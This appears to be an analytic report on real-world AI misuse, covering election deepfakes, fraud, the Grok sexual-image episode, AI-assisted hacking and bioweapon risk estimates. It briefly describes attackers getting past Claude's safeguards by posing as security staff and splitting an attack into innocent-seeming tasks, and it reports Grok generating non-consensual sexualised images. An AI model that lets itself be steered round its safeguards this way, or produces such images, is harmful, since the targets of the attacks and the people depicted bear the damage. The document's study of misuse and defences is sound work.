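AI fakes appeared, but in small numbers. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections. They found no evidence that any of these changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

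The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected and judged that half had no deceptive purpose. They thought someone could have cheaply made something similar to most of the deceptive ones without AI, which makes this another case of substitution.

In the best-known American case, a political consultant paid $150 in January 2024 for a recording that imitated President Joe Biden and told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Thousands of voters received the call, but Biden won easily. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

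The prediction that deepfakes would overturn the elections of 2024 appears to have been wrong. The evidence on smaller effects is weaker, because nobody can measure a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point in a national vote, though a shift that small can decide a close election. In Slovakia's close election of September 2023, a fake recording of the leader of a liberal party discussing vote-rigging spread two days before the vote. His party lost, but nobody can say whether the recording mattered, because many other things influenced the result.

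Chatbots may be more persuasive than fake videos. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that this was about four times the effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The experiments measured how well chatbots can persuade, not whether campaigns use them this way. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do that.

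Governments have had some success with a much older method, placing articles in real newspapers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write long articles in Spanish attacking the United States. Mainstream news outlets in Latin America published them, some with a Chinese company in the byline. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two more campaigns. In one, Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America as a front and used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. In the other, Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

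The Iranian group's social media comments drew little attention. This doesn't fit the lesson OpenAI drew in 2022, when it began to worry more about short posts. Long articles got further in both the Chinese and the Iranian campaigns, because editors published them for an audience that a new social media account doesn't have. Publication shows only that an article could reach readers, and none of these reports includes a measurement of whether anyone changed their mind.

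### Fraud

The workshop's top-ranked crime, impersonation, has become a regular part of fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. Most cases are smaller, such as a phone call that uses a relative's cloned voice to ask for bail money.

In 2025, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. These made up about 2% of its internet crime complaints and 4% of the losses, so the average loss was about twice that for all complaints. The true number of AI frauds is surely higher, because a victim who receives a well-written email can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Brundage and colleagues expected this problem in 2018.

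In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte made one of the few fraud forecasts with a number and a date. It said generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, a rise of about 34% a year. The FBI's total for internet crime losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to about $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 29% a year. That is only a little below Deloitte's forecast, but it is weak evidence that generative AI caused the rise. Losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT existed, and large investment frauds run by teams of human scammers account for much of the money.

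### Sexual deepfakes

Forecasters did much worse on sexual deepfakes. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. Brundage and colleagues mentioned these videos only as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence. The University College London workshop had no separate category for sexual deepfakes.

In autumn 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. In a later survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said they had been victims of such deepfakes. In another, by the American child protection group Thorn, about 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

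The largest known episode began in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit a photograph of a woman to put her in a bikini or less and post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, using a narrower definition and a slightly shorter period, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Neither estimate could separate images of people who had consented from the rest, but even a small fraction of either total would far exceed Deeptrace's count.

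The official exercises missed this misuse, although journalists and women's groups had warned about it from the start. One reason may be that the exercises underrated harms that affect one person at a time. Workshop participants rated the harm of AI-assisted stalking as low for that reason, saying it had "no meaningful scope for operating at scale", but a tool that takes seconds to use can be used against a very large number of people individually.

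Brundage and colleagues also expected websites to help limit misuse. They thought Reddit and other sites had at least somewhat slowed the spread of deepfakes by banning them. In the Grok episode, one company owned both the social network and the tool that made the images.

### Hacking

For several years, publicly known attackers used AI mostly to help with their own work. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had shut out five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used AI for tasks such as translation, research, fixing code and drafting phishing messages.

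By 2025 AI was also carrying out attacks. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to work out how much ransom to demand from each. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

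This matches what the 2018 forecast described, but it came more than two years after the forecast's five-year period ended. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to test its account.

AI has also increased the number of known software flaws that attackers can choose from. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

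Attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many flaws as before, because the share they exploit has held steady while the total has grown much larger. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws give about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The damage has not necessarily doubled, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds of others.

### The PHP2Shell alarm

The clearest recent test of a feared AI-related attack came on 21 October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, with the help of AI models. The flaws could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build a working attack from them before most websites had installed the fixes.

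The worry was reasonable, because something similar had happened three months earlier. The developers of WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, fixed a serious flaw in it on 17 July. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the first probes reached the company's decoy servers the next morning and that mass exploitation followed within 48 hours of the fix.

Attackers tried to repeat this with PHP. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) records the first attempts hours before the flaws were public, and 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests within five days. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that there had been millions of attempts by the second day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Japanese banks took services offline as a precaution.

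Very few attempts worked. By 28 October, the security company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes on its decoy servers, both successes from the same address (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the number of successes had reached at least six a day later.

The difficulty of the attack explains the results on the decoys better than quick patching does. CrowdSec found that no public attack code worked reliably on PHP's default settings. Quick patching surely protected some websites, but GreyNoise had deliberately left the decoys vulnerable. The decoys would not record a skilled attacker with a working method, however, because such an attacker would not waste it on random servers.

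One such attacker seems to have existed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports findings by the Israeli security firm Dream about a suspected Chinese operation on 25 October. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls (devices that guard a network) exposed to the internet and narrowed them to 240 in four countries. They took full control of 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the US government.

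Dream's evidence that AI helped is circumstantial. The attackers' server had Claude Code installed, along with a hacking tool set up to use two Chinese AI models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI wrote them. This makes AI assistance likely, but a capable state group might have managed the same attack without it.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The predicted mass attacks did not happen in October, but the emergency response was still reasonable, because on the first day nobody knew how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and the WordPress case had shown how little time there might be to respond. The targeted break-ins were also serious, although people had feared them far less than an attack on most of the web.

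### Violent plots and biological weapons

Serious alarm about chatbots and biological weapons began in 2023. That spring, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could help people find hard-to-locate information faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the wave of headlines that followed the student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned before a November summit that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

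Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the US Senate a more specific warning in July 2023. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in the missing steps for a biological attack and enable many more people to carry one out. That period ended in July 2026, and no biological attack is publicly known to have involved a chatbot. The warning was about what AI could do, so the absence of attacks doesn't show whether it was right. The evidence on capability is mixed. Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model gave meaningful help, while the 2025 trial with novices in a laboratory found no significant benefit.

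People planning other kinds of violence have consulted chatbots. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people, most of them slightly. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said that he had asked a chatbot about explosives and that another man had supplied him with chemicals.

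The chatbot probably didn't change the outcome in either case. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave the soldier information already available on the internet. He was also an experienced special forces soldier, and the Palm Springs bomber had an accomplice with an interest in explosives. Both might have found the same answers with a search engine, though perhaps more slowly. A proper test would compare the plans of similar attackers with and without chatbots, but there are far too few cases for that.

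In an older British case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot may have strengthened his motive, a risk that the early forecasts covered much less than AI that would give attackers skill. But Chail was mentally ill and had formed his plan before he began talking to the chatbot, so its influence is hard to separate from other factors.

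### What the counts miss

Most of this record comes from AI companies, security firms and news reports, and each source distorts it differently. An AI company sees only what its own customers do, and it chooses which cases to publish. It usually can't see what people do with models they have downloaded. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the threat. Journalists are more likely to mention that a bomber used ChatGPT than that he used a search engine.

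Some offenders also hide their use of AI, so the counts miss some of the more careful users. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI found some had started to remove em dashes from their texts before posting them, because readers take the dashes as a sign of machine writing.

Other figures are too high. The American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse images received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Amazon sent the great majority of the 2025 reports after finding abuse images in material it had collected to train its models, so the rise is not good evidence that more images were being made with AI. A separate count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, is better evidence of growth. It found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

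As more people use AI, more attackers are likely to have used it, even if it never helps anyone commit a crime. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 34% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. If attackers resemble other adults in this respect, about a third of them will have used it too. Only the content of their conversations can show whether AI contributed to an attack.

### What company safeguards prevented

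Companies publish how many accounts they ban, but a ban prevents a crime only if the user does not go elsewhere. According to IT Brew, OpenAI says its models refused clearly malicious requests, but this doesn't cover malicious requests that look innocent. The Chinese group in Anthropic's November 2025 report got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security company and splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the targets. This probably cut the campaign short, but the attackers could have continued with another company's model.

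The Grok episode is a better comparison because several companies had image tools at the same time. X restricted Grok in January 2026 after regulators in several countries opened investigations. Reuters journalists then tested it with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they stated in many of the requests that the person had not consented. Rival chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same or similar requests. None of those companies is known to have had an episode on a comparable scale, so their refusals probably prevented much casual abuse. Refusals would do less to stop a determined user, who can find a "nudify" app.

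Banning a user can also fail to prevent harm when nobody acts on the messages that led to the ban. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan, and the attacker later opened a second account. After the shooting, OpenAI said it would refer more cases to the police. A lower threshold for referral might catch more attackers, but most of the additional reports would be about people who were never going to attack anyone, because very few people who write about violence commit it.

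## Putting base rates into threat models of AI misuse

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so one of the most feared misuses of AI has no base rate. There are records of some of the steps towards such an attack, and Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, combines them into an estimate. He considers only "lone wolves", which he defines as one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

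The model multiplies five numbers. The first is the number of people of a given type who could afford the equipment. The second is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and the third is the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they have to get materials, avoid the police and release the virus. The last two are the share who would try in a given year and the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti does the calculation separately for three groups.

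| Baseline, without further AI progress | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Able to do it in the real world | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.66% | 0.30% | 0.05% |

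The last row is the product of the two rows above it and adds up to about 1% a year. The biologists account for roughly two thirds of this total but are only an eighth of the people able to carry out an attack. Righetti's figures for real-world success are inconsistent. He settles on 50% for graduates in the text, but his tables give 26% or 33%, and the summary tables wrongly label these success rates as the share of people "caught or stopped".

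Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%. He assumes a 40% chance that some known virus could spread widely today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then takes hold. The exact product is 16%. Multiplying 1% by 20% gives 0.2% a year, or one epidemic every 500 years. His own figure of 0.15% comes from computer simulations that drew each input at random from a range, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 1.4%.

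The 0.15% is apparently the median of these simulations, which makes it too low as a forecast. A forecast of an uncertain rate should use the average of the possible rates, and a few very high results pull that average above the median. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the range he gives, their average is between 0.3% and 0.4%. By the same reasoning, the average number of deaths is about four times the 2,000 a year he reports.

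### How often anyone tries

The rate of trying affects the result more than any other part of the chain. For the biologists, the top of Righetti's 90% range for this rate is 100 times the bottom, compared with ten times for the number of biologists and for their success in the laboratory, and four times for the chance of an epidemic. He defines trying as at least a month of serious effort to make a virus as a weapon, and compares several kinds of evidence.

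| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past biological plots by individuals | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill US presidents, as given in the main text | 0.1 |
| The same plots, as given in the appendix | 0.0025 |
| Number of people with extreme beliefs, and how often such people turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey answers about graduates | 0.01 to 100 |
| Survey answers about biologists | 1 to 100 |

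The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. The first row is based on 13 cases since 1993 in which individuals sought biological agents other than toxins. The survey answers come from a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Righetti thinks some of these answers are unreasonably high and treats them as an upper limit.

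The comparison with assassins seems to contain an error. Righetti counts 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War. With an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years, that is about one plot per year for every 400 million adults, which is the figure in his appendix. His main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million, which makes the rate look about thirty times higher.

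The appendix also gives an overall best guess of one attempt per billion people per year, which is 30 times lower than the rate Righetti uses for graduates. Applying that guess to all three groups would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to about 0.003%, but applying it to everyone except the biologists would cut the chance only to about 0.13%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how often trained biologists want to start an epidemic, and the evidence on that is very thin. Righetti argues that biologists are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, citing Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters. But anthrax, unlike an epidemic virus, does not spread from person to person.

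Another check on his rates is the number of attempts they imply. If they hold for everybody in the three groups, including people with no chance of success, there should be about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or 80 in thirty years. The database he uses has 13 cases in about that time, and it counts people who sought any living biological agent, not only viruses that could cause an epidemic. Many failed attempts would leave no trace, as the large gap between public and private estimates of ricin cases suggests, and people who can't succeed may be less likely to try. Even so, the comparison suggests that his rates for graduates and others are too high.

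### What Righetti assumes AI would change

Righetti's main AI scenario begins when a future system passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it must raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It must also help graduates write attack plans that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates as satisfactory, for which the threshold is 7 out of 9. In an earlier exercise, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

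He then raises the graduates' chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the biologists' from 20% to 40%. The simulated number of able people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. (The first figure is lower than the sum of the three groups in the table, probably because it is a median.) The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that rarely try.

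Much of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would also double how often graduates and others try. Multiplying his inputs gives a yearly chance of about 1.1% with this doubling and 0.7% without it. Trials of a chatbot's biological skill cannot test whether the doubling would happen. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices did not support the assumption about skill. It found no gain from chatbots, though its margin of error was just wide enough to include a gain of ten points.

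In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a virus as dangerous as the one that causes COVID-19. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000, mostly because he assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and give their own figures. The reviewers included Gary Ackerman and Kathleen Vogel, who have both published work questioning common assumptions about bioterrorism. The group's median estimate was 0.1% a year without the AI advance and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers before giving theirs, so their estimates support his less than independent estimates would. They also disagreed widely, and in several cases one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

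### A survey overtaken by its own threshold

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute survey forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, without first seeing Righetti's estimates. They then gave new forecasts for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some capability. The question covered accidents and attacks by states as well as terrorism, so the forecasts are not for misuse alone.

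| Median estimate | Event | Baseline, per year | With more capable AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone-wolf attack that kills over 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey | Any human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The estimates in the three rows roughly agree, but they aren't independent. Righetti used answers from the same survey to set several of his inputs, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had answered that survey well.

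The 1.5% in the last row is the experts' forecast if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Goldstein and Sastry describe an earlier mistake of this kind, in which AI scores on a mathematics test were well above experts' forecasts by 2023.

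The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now, because the experts gave that figure for an imagined system that they thought was at least five years away. They may have expected that system to be better at everything else too. Passing the test so early may mean that AI is more dangerous than the experts believed, or that the test is a poorer sign of danger than they believed. The laboratory trial with novices, which started two months after o3's result, somewhat supports the second explanation. Asking the same experts again would show which explanation they favor.

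The survey also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two measures were also in place, which would remove about nine tenths of the increase. The first measure combined protection against users who try to get round a model's restrictions with a ban on releasing the most capable models for download. The second legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These estimates are opinions about measures that nobody has tested against a real attacker. Safeguards on a company's own servers also have no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

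### The argument over past rates

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the published evidence does not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It reviews four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One did not compare chatbots with the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 did, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to show whether it was significant.

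These studies are weak evidence for either side. A study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect, and the same contractor worked on three of the four. A table in the paper also lists a non-significant increase for every study with an internet comparison, which goes beyond what Anthropic published.

Peppin and colleagues' stronger argument is that getting information is only one step in an attack, so researchers should analyse the whole chain instead of testing what information a model can provide. They are also sceptical about AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules, because these tools still make basic errors, lack data and take expertise to use. They don't rule out future danger, and write that "such dismissal would be irresponsible". Their evidence ends in early 2025, so it doesn't cover the several generations of models released since.

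Righetti attempts the analysis they ask for, and his model shows a limit to their argument. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, doubling the share of people who get through one step doubles the total risk, even if the other steps are hard enough to keep that total small. Their argument is stronger if the people whom AI helps through the early steps are the ones most likely to fail later. Righetti accepts that this is plausible, because someone who succeeds in a laboratory without help is probably unusually capable, but he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for the difference.

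The main reply to the sceptics is that AI could change skill, access and monitoring at the same time, so the past rate of attacks would no longer be a guide. For example, AI could shorten the time a would-be attacker has to persist. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. If AI cut the time needed from a year to three months, four times as many people would last long enough, even if nobody's motives had changed.

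AI could also make misuse harder or easier to detect overall. A beginner who has to ask professionals for advice may be reported to the police, and a chatbot removes the need to ask them. But an AI company can keep a record of the conversation, which a textbook's publisher can't do.

The effects of changes like these multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of trying rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A forecaster who looks at each change separately will therefore underestimate their combined effect.

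Past rates are useful for the steps that AI has changed least. A virologist gains less from an AI tutor than a beginner does, so the history of insider attacks is still relevant to estimating the risk from specialists. Beginners' past failures are a poor guide to their skill with AI, which has to be measured in new trials. Motive is the hardest to judge, because it depends partly on what people believe they can do.

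Goldstein and Sastry's distinction between plausibility, performance and observed use helps separate these kinds of evidence. Testers who act as attackers can establish plausibility. Researchers measure performance with exams, experiments and cost comparisons with existing tools, and investigators look for actual use in company records, journalism and incident databases. The virologists' test measures performance, but only data on observed use can show how often people attempt misuse.

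Capability tests and records of actual use can both mislead. If testers can't make a model do something, the model may be incapable of it, or they may have asked the wrong way. Goldstein and Sastry suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a model as capable if it comes close. Records of actual use avoid that problem but may not predict future use, since an attacker who ignored last year's model may take up the next one. Investigators also need to note who the attackers are and what they use the model for. Terrorists might ask for help with timing and communications rather than the chemistry that analysts expect, which would call for different defences.

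### When to restrict a capability

Even a well-supported estimate of risk does not settle what to do about it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides responses into three stages. Governments and companies can limit what attackers can do, reduce the harm once an attack is under way, or respond afterwards, for instance by punishing the attacker. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages, because more is known by then about what the person intended. Limits on AI systems also affect everyone who uses them for something harmless.

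When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capability are more likely to be justified when later measures don't work well enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. They express the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

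Benefit relative to cost = (harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of value lost)

A restriction is worth having if the result is above 1. Suppose the value of legitimate use is ten times the harm from misuse, and a restriction would prevent half of the harm while destroying 1% of the value. The result is 0.1 × 50, or 5, so the restriction is worth having. If attackers were 30 times rarer, the result would drop to about 0.17, and the same restriction would destroy about six times as much value as the harm it prevented. Righetti's sources for the rate of trying differ by far more than a factor of 30, so the formula can't settle the argument about biological weapons. It does support measures that place very little burden on legitimate users, which are worth having even if attackers are rare.

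Two of Anderljung and Hazell's examples show how the answer depends on the type of misuse. In 2021, researchers used a drug-discovery program to predict poisons, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Once someone has released a nerve agent, people can do little to limit the harm, so Anderljung and Hazell favour controlling access to such programs. They think controls on chemical ingredients and on companies that make molecules to order probably matter even more.

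Their other example is phishing messages tailored to the victim. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a language model that refused to write one would often refuse to write the other. Here they put more weight on detecting abuse after it starts, for example by investigating users who repeatedly produce suspicious text. Email providers already do something similar with spam. One cited study estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it.

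### Learning from fraud and from rare attacks

Incident data can correct a model of fraud within a year. The FBI received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, so chance alone would change the total by only about 1%. If a model predicted that such fraud would double and complaints stayed level, the model would probably be wrong. The main source of error is that a change in how people report crime could look like a change in crime itself.

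We can learn almost nothing about the risk of a lone-wolf epidemic from incident data. If Righetti's AI scenario came true tomorrow and the risk rose to 1.05% a year, the chance of no epidemic in the following ten years would still be 90%, compared with 98.5% at his baseline of 0.15%. It would take about 330 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.15% over 1.05% by a factor of 20. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by a factor of seven, but that evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

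Counting attempts would give an answer much sooner. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year at the baseline and 5.2 in the AI scenario. If every attempt came to light, three or four years of records would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates by the same factor of 20. If only one in thirty did, it would take about a century. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information are better placed than outsiders to narrow down the rate of attempts. For AI misuse in general, Goldstein and Sastry suggest letting companies report incidents anonymously to a trusted outside body, as long as reporting remains voluntary.
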